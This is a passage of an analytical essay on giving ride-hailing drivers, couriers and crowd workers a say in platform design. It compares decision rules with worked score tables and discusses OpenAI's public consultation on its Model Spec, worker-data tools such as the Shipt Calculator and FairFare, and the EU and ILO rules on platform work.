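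Umbrello (2018), in *The moral psychology of value sensitive design*, argues that moral intuitions are not enough to judge a new technology but are very useful for informing its design. This seems the best way to treat a driver's sense that an instant lock is unfair. Her intuition gives the company a reason to investigate how the lock affects people, though the findings may or may not support her.

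Manders-Huits's criticism applies to developers too. A developer's preference for instant locks is also just something a person happens to hold, and it needs reasons as much as the driver's does. The criticism therefore can't justify ignoring workers in favor of developers.

Workers' agreement can also be part of what makes a rule right. If drivers bear nearly all the burden of a short notice period and freely accept it, outsiders have little reason to object. But drivers' agreement can't justify a rule that lets them discriminate against passengers, who would be harmed and have not agreed to it.

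### Reasons to give workers more weight

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, a view called the all-affected principle. Qian and colleagues based their sessions on a similar belief, that the people most affected by a system's decisions should help shape it. Drivers have a strong claim under this principle, since a mistaken account closure can cost them weeks of income.

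Account closures also affect passengers, drivers' families and victims of identity theft. The principle that affected people should have a say includes all of them, but it doesn't specify how much say each should have. A more useful version gives people influence in proportion to what they stand to lose. Drivers would then have a large say over closures and a small one over the layout of passengers' receipts. Individual developers, who usually lose very little either way, would have influence mainly as representatives of the company, its customers or the public.

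Workers also know things about the work that developers don't. One crowd worker told Qian and colleagues about an upsetting task that its designer had apparently not considered sensitive. One task designer "very rarely" read the platform's definition of sensitive content, because they thought they already knew what it covered. A warning based only on that designer's intuition could easily miss what upsets workers.

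Workers' knowledge is a reason to believe them about certain facts, but it does not automatically entitle them to decide. A platform might hire a fraud expert for her knowledge without giving her a vote. Drivers know how a locked account affects their ability to pay rent, but they cannot know how many locked accounts belonged to thieves. The company has that figure and should share it with drivers before asking them to choose a rule.

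Many workers cannot bargain over the rules or afford to leave. Ten of the 12 Chicago drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study relied on their earnings for basic needs. If people in that position keep driving after a rule changes, that is weak evidence that they find the rule acceptable. Giving them a say in the design can partly make up for their lack of bargaining power.

This argument is weaker for freelancers with plenty of clients, who can turn down a bad one. It also supports unions and legal protection at least as strongly as design sessions, because a company can cancel the sessions whenever it likes. People who cannot leave most need protection from the worst rules, rather than extra influence over every detail of the app.

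### Reasons to leave some decisions to developers

Developers know more than workers about what they can build. The operations associate whom Qian and colleagues interviewed said strict production deadlines left little time to test AI that would sort tasks by type of content. Severity ratings were also hard to standardise because cultures differ. A platform that promised workers they would never see racist material, and then relied on a poor classifier, would leave them worse off than one that honestly warned them they might see it.

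"We can't build it" may mean that nobody knows how, or that the company does not want to pay. A platform employee in Hsieh and colleagues' study put the cost of a new feature at $650,000, which a large platform might well be able to afford. Deadlines are also partly a matter of choice. Developers should have the final word on what is technically possible, but workers can reasonably dispute how much money and time a protection is worth.

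Safety is a better reason to limit workers' say. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform may have to lock the driver's account before hearing from the driver, and a vote among drivers would not remove its duty to other passengers. Drivers could still negotiate their pay during the lock and the deadline for human review.

Workers' input cannot override a law that requires a platform to suspend someone. But companies also choose rules to reduce their risk of being sued. Qian and colleagues list liability protection as the platforms' priority when workers sign up, while workers' priority at that stage is protection from sensitive tasks. Lower legal risk is a real benefit to the company and should be weighed with its other costs and benefits, but it does not show that a rule is fair.

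Developers may also speak for people who did not attend the sessions, such as customers, the public and other workers. One task designer disliked the idea of being "scanned or judged" by an automated review of their warnings. Qian and colleagues warn that task designers who feel overpoliced may take their work to another platform, which would leave fewer tasks for workers who never attended a session. A platform could make the same objection to almost any protection, though, so it should have some evidence that task designers would leave.

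Companies are also better placed to speak for absent customers than for drivers whose accounts they have closed. They have customers' complaints and a commercial reason to take them seriously, but less reason to look after those drivers. Researchers can ask the drivers directly. They can also ask newcomers, who may want different things from the experienced drivers who tend to join studies. Developers' judgement matters most on questions that nobody else can answer, such as whether a fraud detector works.

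### When workers ask for too little

People sometimes lower their demands to fit poor conditions, and philosophers call the result "adaptive preferences". One crowd worker interviewed by Qian and colleagues reported being "used to" reviewing harmful content. A task designer worried that the work could be "a little numbing" and that workers might stop paying attention to their own well-being. Experienced ride-hailing drivers may have adapted similarly when they settled for partial information about trips.

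Some adjustments to working conditions are harmless. A driver may start working nights because they pay better and come to enjoy the empty roads. A researcher could check whether she has merely given up on daytime work by asking what she would choose if days paid the same. She may not take the question seriously unless she believes days could pay the same.

*Capability Sensitive Design* offers another check by looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Drivers might say in a survey that they are satisfied with an appeals chatbot that never changes a decision, but they would still be unable to contest a mistake. Looking at capabilities makes it harder for a company to take low expectations as approval, although someone must still decide which capabilities matter.

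The objection is that discounting what people say they want is paternalistic. One worker told Qian and colleagues that many others don't care whether a task is sensitive and "just want to do it and collect their money". Some may have become numb. Others may fully understand the task and need the money for rent, and a platform that withheld it for their own good would make them poorer.

Two task designers' views illustrate this dilemma. One feared that higher pay for disturbing tasks would tempt people who were sensitive to such content. The other suggested that platforms should not publicise the higher pay, partly because workers might then ignore the warnings. The concern about pressure is reasonable, but workers need to know the pay to decide whether the task is worth it. A platform could reduce the pressure by also offering enough harmless work at a decent rate.

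Researchers can also use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss answers they dislike, and the theories behind Stein and colleagues' and Imteyaz and colleagues' studies carry this risk. If researchers question whether a contented worker has adapted to poor conditions, they should examine a discontented worker's reasons just as closely.

If workers may have adapted their preferences to poor options, that is a good reason to offer them something better and ask again, but not to take away what they have chosen. Qian and colleagues recommend that platforms regularly let workers set and revisit their preferences, instead of asking only once at sign-up. Short introductions to the main kinds of sensitive content would prompt workers to think about their limits. If a worker has seen the alternatives and still wants the disturbing tasks, the platform should usually respect that choice, as long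 as it doesn't harm other workers.

### Four ways to decide how accounts close

Suppose a platform is choosing between three ways to close drivers' accounts. Workers and developers have scored each one from 0 to 10, and the table shows each group's average scores.

| Option | Workers' score | Developers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | 1 | 9 |
| Human review if the driver appeals | 5 | 7 |
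| Human review before closure | 9 | 3 |

#### Advice only

If workers only advise, the developers read the workers' scores and then choose automatic closure, which the developers rated 9. This is quick and makes clear who is responsible for the result. Workers can still change the outcome by persuading developers. If stories of mistaken closures led the developers to lower their score for automatic closure from 9 to 6, they would choose review on appeal. But if the stories don't persuade the developers, the workers can do nothing more.

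#### Weighted scores

The platform could instead combine the two scores, giving the workers a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

combined score = *w* × workers' score + (1 − *w*) × developers' score

This comes to 9 − 8*w* for automatic closure, 7 − 2*w* for review on appeal, and 3 + 6*w* for prior review.

| Workers' weight | Automatic closure | Review on appeal | Prior review | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
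| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | Automatic closure |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 5.4 | Review on appeal |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 | Prior review |

Automatic closure scores highest when the workers' weight is below one third, review on appeal when it is between one third and one half, and prior review when it is above one half. Anyone who sets the weight after seeing the scores can therefore choose which option wins.

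The arguments for and against giving workers more weight don't produce a specific number, such as 0.4, so someone has to choose one. The food charity in Lee and colleagues' study let the participants choose the weights themselves, which is a better solution than giving each person one vote. Uber had well over 100 drivers for every employee in 2018, so one vote each would have given drivers about 99% of the weight. In Qian and colleagues' study, which had 11 workers and 15 task designers, it would have given the task designers a majority. A platform that lets participants choose the weights should fix them before anyone scores the options.

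#### A protected minimum

Under this rule, the platform rejects any option that workers score below 4, and developers choose from the rest. Workers give automatic closure a 1, so it is rejected. The developers then choose review on appeal, which they prefer to prior review by 7 to 3.

Requiring a minimum average score suits people who cannot easily leave, because it rules out what they find intolerable and lets developers choose among the remaining options. But the result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. If it were 6, only prior review would pass, and if it were 1, automatic closure would pass too. An average can also hide disagreement. If five of ten drivers score review on appeal at 1 and the other five score it at 9, the average is 5 and the option passes, although half the drivers find it intolerable.

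Passengers also need a minimum. Prior review would fall below it if a driver accused of assault could keep picking people up for a week. The platform might then find that none of its options meets both minimums and have to write a new one, such as locking the driver's account immediately but continuing to pay the driver until a person decides the case, within two days.

#### Joint decision or veto

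A platform could also require workers and developers to agree, but this helps whichever group prefers the current rule, because that rule stays in place if they don't agree. If the platform already closes accounts automatically, developers can refuse both alternatives and keep the rule they like best. Workers can do the same if the platform already reviews cases before closing accounts, but on most platforms the current rule is not the one workers prefer.

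A deadline and an independent arbitrator would make it harder for either side to hold out. The arbitrator might well choose review on appeal, the only option that both groups score at 5 or higher. Joint decisions suit rules that will bind both sides for years, but they would be too slow for every change to a fraud detector.

Requiring broad agreement can exclude principles that most participants support. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public "constitution" for its chatbot, 58% of participants supported a statement that AI should address and rectify historical injustices and biases in its decision-making, and 27% opposed it. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*, the statement was left out for lack of consensus, as was another with 56% support. A simple majority rule would have included both. However, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*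 (2026) points out that the principles most participants chose would govern the model even for users who disagreed with them. A high threshold gives those users some protection.

For account closures, the protected minimum seems the best of the four. It prevents the worst result for workers without needing a precise value for *w*, and it lets developers choose a cheaper or faster option that workers can accept. But it works only if the groups' scores mean roughly what they appear to mean.

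### Comparing a driver's score with a developer's

A driver might give automatic closure a 1 because she would lose her home, while a developer might give prior review a 3 because it would add a few months of dull work. The formula counts a point from either of them equally, but there is no obvious way to check whether a point represents the same amount of harm or benefit to each.

Small differences in how people use the scale can change the winner. Suppose the workers feel the same as before but avoid extreme numbers, so they score the three options 3, 5 and 7 instead of 1, 5 and 9. Automatic closure now wins at any weight below one half, and prior review wins only above two thirds. At a weight of 0.4, the winner changes from review on appeal to automatic closure.

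People can also exaggerate their scores on purpose. If the developers scored both kinds of human review at 1 and kept automatic closure at 9, automatic closure would again win whenever the workers' weight was below one half. Workers could exploit the protected minimum just as easily by lowering their score for review on appeal from 5 to 3, which would eliminate that option and leave only prior review.

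Statisticians can rescale the scores so that each group has the same average and spread. This corrects for cautious scoring, but it also assumes that the groups care equally about the result, when drivers may have far more at stake. A Borda count uses rankings instead of scores, so it needs no rescaling, but it does not capture how strongly people feel.

Asking about consequences would help more. A researcher could ask drivers how many days of pay they could lose before missing rent, and ask developers how many staff hours each kind of review would take. The answers would give people something more concrete to argue about, although days and hours couldn't be added together to determine the best option. For a protected minimum, the researcher could ask each driver whether she could live with a rule, and why not. That requires much less precision than a scale from 0 to 10, though it still gives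 people a reason to exaggerate.

### Giving priority to workers' accounts of harm

Qian and colleagues, who used no scores, took workers' well-being as their main moral standard. When accounts conflicted, they gave priority to workers' descriptions of harm and doubts about protections. They treated statements from task designers and platform staff as reflecting a particular position rather than as neutral descriptions. They did this because, as academics who study crowdsourcing and AI safety, they had more in common with those groups than with crowd workers.

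This correction is sensible because a task designer who has never spent hours labelling violent images is poorly placed to say that the work does little harm. The correction also makes the researchers' influence visible, which answers part of Manders-Huits's complaint about designers who hide their own judgements.

But workers are not the best source on everything. Whether detailed warnings would drive people away, for example, is a factual question that a test would settle better than giving priority to either side. The researchers' rule covers harm and protections, so it allows for such tests, provided that readers do not take it to mean that workers are always right.

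Workers' well-being can also conflict with their wishes. A worker who wants every available task, however disturbing, may be harming her health, and a researcher committed to her well-being might restrict her tasks even though this overrides her choice. The rule also does not help when workers disagree, as they did over filters.

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The participants were members of the public rather than platform workers, but OpenAI faced the same problem of how much weight to give their views when they disagreed with its rules.

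About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

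The 80% may overstate support for the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, an AI model wrote and tested the proposals. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the participants could not see. It was also less willing to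 change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not.

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
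| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The adopted wording appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) allows a persuasive speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities. The change was modest because the old wording already allowed general political persuasion.

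OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Participants judged one request at a time, and help with a single letter can look harmless, but they were not asked to consider what would happen if campaigns sent millions of them. The Model Spec describes a 41-year-old father who asks the chatbot to change his mind about a candidate. The chatbot should offer him general arguments but no persuasion designed for him, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This reason concerns harm to other people, so it doesn't depend on the father being a poor judge of his own interests. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also bans individualised campaign messages, even if a person checks them before they go out.

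The decision on erotica is harder to assess. OpenAI agreed with the participants in principle but wanted better safeguards first, and the October 2025 version still allowed such content only in limited contexts. Caution was reasonable, because participants had not considered children's safety or emotional reliance on chatbots when they ranked the answers. But a company can agree with a change and still postpone it indefinitely. If a ride-hailing platform agreed in principle to review account closures beforehand but said it needed more product work, its software would keep closing accounts without that review.

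In the terms of the account-closure example, this was only advice, because OpenAI kept the final decision, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes. OpenAI published its reasons and the participants' responses, which is more than many companies do, but it did not check the final proposals with the people whose answers had prompted them. A consultation that the company can overrule gives the public some influence but not control, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. Users who dislike the result can try another chatbot, while a driver who depends on one app may have no alternative.

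#### From ratings to a shorter list of values

The same participants rated what each chatbot answer should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these ratings into scores for AI answers. In the fuller version of the method, each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from one person. This is a compromise between weighting criteria in proportion to the number of people who rated them and ignoring that number, and a different formula could favour different answers.

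In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so a score can reflect the group's preferences fairly well and still often be wrong about an individual's.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always better, and that their shorter list of criteria, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible ones for each request, often reflects the dominant views. In one request, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants favoured stating a clear moral objection to discrimination, but they also favoured a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. The shorter list kept criteria on the legal risks, the business case for women leaders, challenging the stereotype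 and not encouraging men-only advertising. It left out the moral objection, so a chatbot could get full marks without saying that the discrimination was wrong.

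## What happens to the results after the sessions

OpenAI could act on the public's suggestions because it writes the rules for its own chatbot. Researchers who run design sessions with drivers or crowd workers rarely control the software the workers want to change, so recommendations from the sessions usually take effect only if a platform adopts them or a law requires them.

### How much power participants get

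Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 people who had written them. They distinguish four levels of participation. For example, a platform setting a rule about locked accounts consults drivers if it asks them to rank three possible rules, includes them if they also discuss the rules, and collaborates with them if they help write the rules. Drivers own the process if they decide how it runs and what comes out of it, including whether software should lock accounts at all.

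Most of the projects only consulted people.

| What happened | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Researchers asked about preferences or values | 68 |
| Researchers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants had a say in the AI model itself | 8 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| People from the community took part throughout | 3 |
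| Participants could reject AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They looked for projects that designed an AI system, so a project whose participants had persuaded the researchers not to use AI would probably not have qualified. The low number for the AI model is more worrying for platform workers, because drivers complain mainly about how the software matches, pays and suspends them, and a better interface would not change that.

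Many of the interviewees had wanted to do more, but academics had to publish quickly and find money for the next year, and people in companies had to meet targets set by senior management. One interviewee had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants said.

### The charge of participation-washing

In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of participation-washing, which means presenting a decision as participatory when the participants had no influence on it. Delgado and colleagues note that Sloane's group separates participation as work, as consultation and as justice. This distinction matters for crowd workers because someone who labels 10,000 images has taken part in building an AI system, but only by working on it. A company that called this system participatory would be using the workers' labour as false evidence that they had a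 say in it.

Some researchers interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended limited participation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. Another pointed out that people can't vote a hundred times a day on how to allocate resources. Delgado and colleagues also do not argue that every project should hand over ownership.

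These are fair points, and a two-hour session is not participation-washing if the researchers say plainly that they are only collecting advice. But a session is not always better than nothing. It can use up the patience of workers whom researchers have already interviewed several times, and a platform can cite it as a reason not to negotiate with a union. A company could answer much of the charge of participation-washing by publishing what participants asked for, which requests it adopted and why it refused the rest.

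### Why recommendations stall

Most worker-centred projects end with suggestions for platforms that go no further. Earlier interviews by Ma and colleagues with designers from eight platforms in five countries help to explain why. Some designers wanted to improve couriers' conditions but had little power to do so. In one case, designers had noticed that couriers used the app differently at night, but product managers prioritised new features over fixing it.

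Designers also said that platforms neglected couriers because there were always more people willing to do the work. Competition can change this faster than design research can. When the Chinese company JD entered food delivery in 2025, it offered welfare benefits to attract couriers, and its rivals had to follow. Couriers have also brought about changes themselves. In Lisbon, so many waited at fast-food restaurants that some restaurants gave them a table, then a corner, and eventually a pick-up counter with a screen showing orders.

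Even when a platform adopts an idea, workers may not get what they hoped for. DoorDash opened its own DashMart shops in 2020 and hired full-time couriers with benefits. Ma and colleagues interviewed designers who saw this as a way to make the work more secure, but a later investigation found that it gave managers more control and couriers less flexibility.

#### Other people in the chain

Ma and colleagues argue that improving conditions for one group of workers affects everyone else in the chain, including restaurant staff. Their main example is a 2025 price war between three Chinese platforms. Discounts multiplied the number of orders, which cooks and packers had to handle without a matching rise in pay, and kitchen staff and couriers blamed each other for delays. This does not quite support the argument, because the extra work came from the discounts rather than from better conditions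 for couriers.

When platforms cancelled fines for late deliveries or gave couriers more flexibility, office workers with short lunch breaks complained on social media. Restaurant kitchens could face a similar problem if, for example, a platform paid couriers for waiting and then pressed restaurants to cook faster. Researchers who design a rule with couriers should therefore show it to restaurant staff before recommending it.

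Couriers' interests can also conflict with one another. Ma and colleagues built a prototype to strengthen the couriers' community by letting them share good places to wait, such as shaded trees or friendly restaurants. Many did not want to share widely because they feared losing their "territories" to competitors. Others used the tool to flag difficult customers and unfriendly neighbourhoods, which helped their colleagues but risked stigmatising the people who lived there. The researchers learned about these problems only because they let people use the prototype, since almost anyone in a workshop would agree that sharing places to wait is a good idea.

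### Turkopticon and Dynamo

Two tools for Mechanical Turk got much further. Workers there had no official way to rate the task designers who judged their work. One of the tools, Turkopticon, was a browser extension developed by Lilly Irani and colleagues. It let workers review task designers and read one another's reviews before accepting a task. Few tools from academic research last as long as Turkopticon did. *Worker Perspectives on Designs for a Crowdwork Co-operative* (Bates, Checco and Gerakopoulou, 2022) reports that it was actively maintained from 2008 to 2019.

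Dynamo, which Niloufar Salehi and colleagues presented in 2015, helped the same workers organise. They could propose, discuss and vote for campaigns anonymously. Workers used it to write guidelines for academics who post tasks and to run a letter-writing campaign to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive.

Turkopticon worked because it helped workers decide which tasks to accept, a decision that was already theirs. It didn't need Amazon to change anything, but that also limited what it could do. A bad review might drive some workers away from a task designer, but it could not make the designer pay for rejected work. Workers could ask Amazon for such a change through Dynamo's campaigns, though Amazon was free to ignore them.

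### The Shipt Calculator

Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it began replacing this formula with an algorithm it did not publish. Shipt said the new system was fairer, but many workers thought their pay had fallen.

Organisers had already begun collecting screenshots of workers' pay and typing the figures into a spreadsheet. In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe working with these organisers and the non-profit Coworker.org to automate the process. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software extracted the figures. The organisers chose text messages over a website because many workers had no desktop computer. They also helped decide which questions to study and edited the messages sent to workers.

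The old formula was public, so the researchers could calculate what each order would have paid before the change. One worker received $14 for a $187.55 order that would have paid $19.07 under the old formula. In return for their data, workers who sent in at least ten orders could ask for the same comparison for their own pay.

The final analysis covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. On average, workers earned 57 cents more per order under the new algorithm, but just over 40% earned less. Half of that group lost at least 10%, and the same people tended to lose week after week. Shipt could therefore have truthfully said that average pay had risen, even though a large minority had taken an unannounced pay cut.

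The 40% figure may not apply to Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000, because organisers recruited participants through workers' forums, and people who suspected a cut had more reason to join. The software also misread some screenshots, such as reading $16 as $6, which would look like a pay cut under the new algorithm. The researchers removed orders where the pay and tip did not add up to the total, which should have caught many of these mistakes.

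Some Shipt workers went on strike in Birmingham, Alabama, in October 2020 and demanded to know how the algorithm set their pay. Calacci and Pentland don't claim that their tool caused the strike or changed what Shipt paid. When they wrote the paper, no group of workers had used the tool without researchers, mainly because somebody still had to analyse the data.

### FairFare and a Colorado law

A drivers' union in Colorado had a clearer use for its data. In 2023 it had failed to get a transparency bill passed, and some organisers thought that lawmakers had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because they could cite internal figures. The union planned to try again in 2024. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, describe the tool they built with the union to measure the "take rate", the platform's share of the fare:

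take rate = platform's fees ÷ (passenger's payment − tip) × 100

Drivers changed the project before it collected any data. The researchers had wanted passengers to scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid. Union members warned that Uber might deactivate a driver if a passenger complained. The researchers instead used Argyle, a service that retrieves a driver's trip records, including the passenger's price, once the driver links an Uber account.

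Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 trips, on which Uber kept an average of 30%. The researchers excluded trips on which Uber's fee was negative, such as those with a large passenger discount, so the true average was somewhat lower. Drivers who answered a survey guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares and thought 21% would be fair. It actually took 33%. The data thus supported the drivers' complaint that Uber took more than they considered fair, but also showed that they had greatly overestimated its share.

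Colorado's governor signed the new bill in June 2024. Starting in February 2025, it requires companies such as Uber to show on one screen after each trip what the passenger paid and what the driver received. They must also give drivers more information about ride offers, more time to consider them and a clearer deactivation process. The law sets no maximum take rate and no minimum pay.

It is hard to say how much FairFare contributed to this. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. Their evidence is a 45-minute interview with two organisers, who said the figures helped them prepare for negotiations and decide what to ask for. The organisers wanted to keep working with the researchers, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union, so neither side was likely to be very critical. The organisers also found averages less persuasive than extreme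 cases, such as trips on which Uber took 80% or more. This is understandable in a campaign, but lawmakers should also see the average before deciding how common the problem is.

### What ordinary sessions lack

In the Shipt and Colorado projects, organisers had a question they wanted answered before the researchers arrived, and they knew how they would use the answer. Their members also trusted them enough to share pay records. An academic who recruits twelve drivers through Reddit lacks both advantages.

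The questions were also narrow enough to answer with records that workers could obtain. Drivers in Colorado had first talked about misleading bonuses, as the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' sessions had. But to study bonus offers, they would have had to take screenshots within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The union and researchers agreed to study fares instead, so the suspicion about bonuses remained untested. Pay is still a sensible place to start. In *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that both gig workers and policy experts wanted better data on pay and unpaid time.

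A drawback of working with an organisation is that it will want results that help its campaign. Calacci and colleagues say that when the figures did not support the organisers' arguments, the organisers looked for other data that did. Researchers can deal with this by agreeing in advance to publish the results whatever they are.

These four tools are also the ones people remember. Other researchers may have had union partners, narrow questions and good data, and still achieved nothing. So the cases show that such projects can succeed, but not how often they do.

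### Workers as researchers

The Shipt Calculator drew on a tradition called workers' inquiry, which Calacci and Pentland trace to Italy in the 1960s. Workers and their allies studied workplace conditions, both to learn about them and to build organisations that could change them. In the version Calacci and Pentland favour, workers choose the questions and should eventually be able to investigate without academics.

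In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers are the researchers. The project applies this tradition in several countries and adapts its methods to the workers' economic and political circumstances. Because the workers help interpret the findings, an academic is less likely to turn a complaint about pay into a theory about technology unchallenged.

Before the June 2026 vote on the ILO's convention on platform work, the project also used its findings in a report that assessed what the draft would do for data workers and recommended improvements. This was a good use of research because the report reached the debate while the text could still change. But the delegates did not have to follow the recommendations, and workers who choose their own research questions can still get nothing more than a report.

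### Platforms that workers own

Workers who owned their platform could adopt a rule without having to persuade anyone else. Bates and colleagues interviewed 20 US crowd workers. The idea of such a co-operative came up with four of the first ten, and the researchers then asked the other ten about it directly. Some workers found the researchers' earlier idea, a tool that would detect hidden quality checks in tasks, too confrontational and preferred a co-operative.

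A co-operative could spend all its income on pay and on improving the platform, but it would have to attract clients away from Mechanical Turk and hire programmers. It could instead take tasks from Mechanical Turk and distribute them among its members under its own rules. This would solve the shortage of tasks, but it might break Amazon's terms and get members banned. Bates and colleagues outlined the software as a starting point for further design but did not produce a working platform.

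Ma and colleagues note that many co-operatives struggle with money and governance, and that most eventually fail. Ownership also would not remove conflicts with customers. A drivers' co-operative that gave members 72 hours' notice before every suspension would still have to decide what to do about a driver accused of assault. But its members would make that decision themselves, and would lose passengers if they got it badly wrong.

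### Laws that require platforms to listen

Most platform workers will keep working for companies they do not own. The two new international texts differ in how much opportunity they give these workers to be heard.

| | EU Platform Work Directive | ILO Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing or substantially changing automated systems | Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives | Platforms must tell workers and their representatives about the systems they use |
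| Position in early December 2026 | Four of 27 member states met the deadline for national laws | Adopted, but not in force |

The consultation rule in Article 13 of the directive comes closest to giving participatory design the legal support it had in Scandinavia. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. A researcher who has run design sessions with drivers could be that expert.

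But Article 13 covers only people with an employment relationship, so it leaves out the genuinely self-employed. Where it does apply, a platform can consult the drivers and still introduce the system over their objections, although a separate rule requires a human to decide on suspensions.

The ILO convention covers workers of any employment status, but it puts the duty to consult on governments instead of platforms. Under Article 24, governments must consult the most representative organisations of employers and workers when they implement the convention. They must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and companies may use this protection as a reason to reveal little about their algorithms.

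Article 15 offers workers a review when a platform withholds money it owes them, but only if an automated system generated the decision. It therefore seems to exclude cases where a task designer personally rejects a crowd worker's finished work, although the worker loses the same amount either way.

The convention will also take time to have any legal effect. It becomes enforceable in a country only after that country ratifies it, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026). It first comes into force a year after two countries have ratified it, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. Bot Populi reports that the United States and New Zealand voted against it and that 14 governments abstained, including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Many of the workers in the studies described so far live in the United States, India or the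 United Kingdom. These governments can still ratify the convention, but drivers in Chicago will probably get more from a state law like Colorado's in the next few years.

Human Rights Watch urges governments to involve workers and their organisations in implementing the convention. The same advice applies in the many member states that still have to write the EU directive into national law. Lawmakers there could go further than the directive and require, for example, that a platform keep paying a driver while it investigates. A union that has asked its members about this can take their answers to lawmakers now, whereas research published in two years may come after the law has passed.
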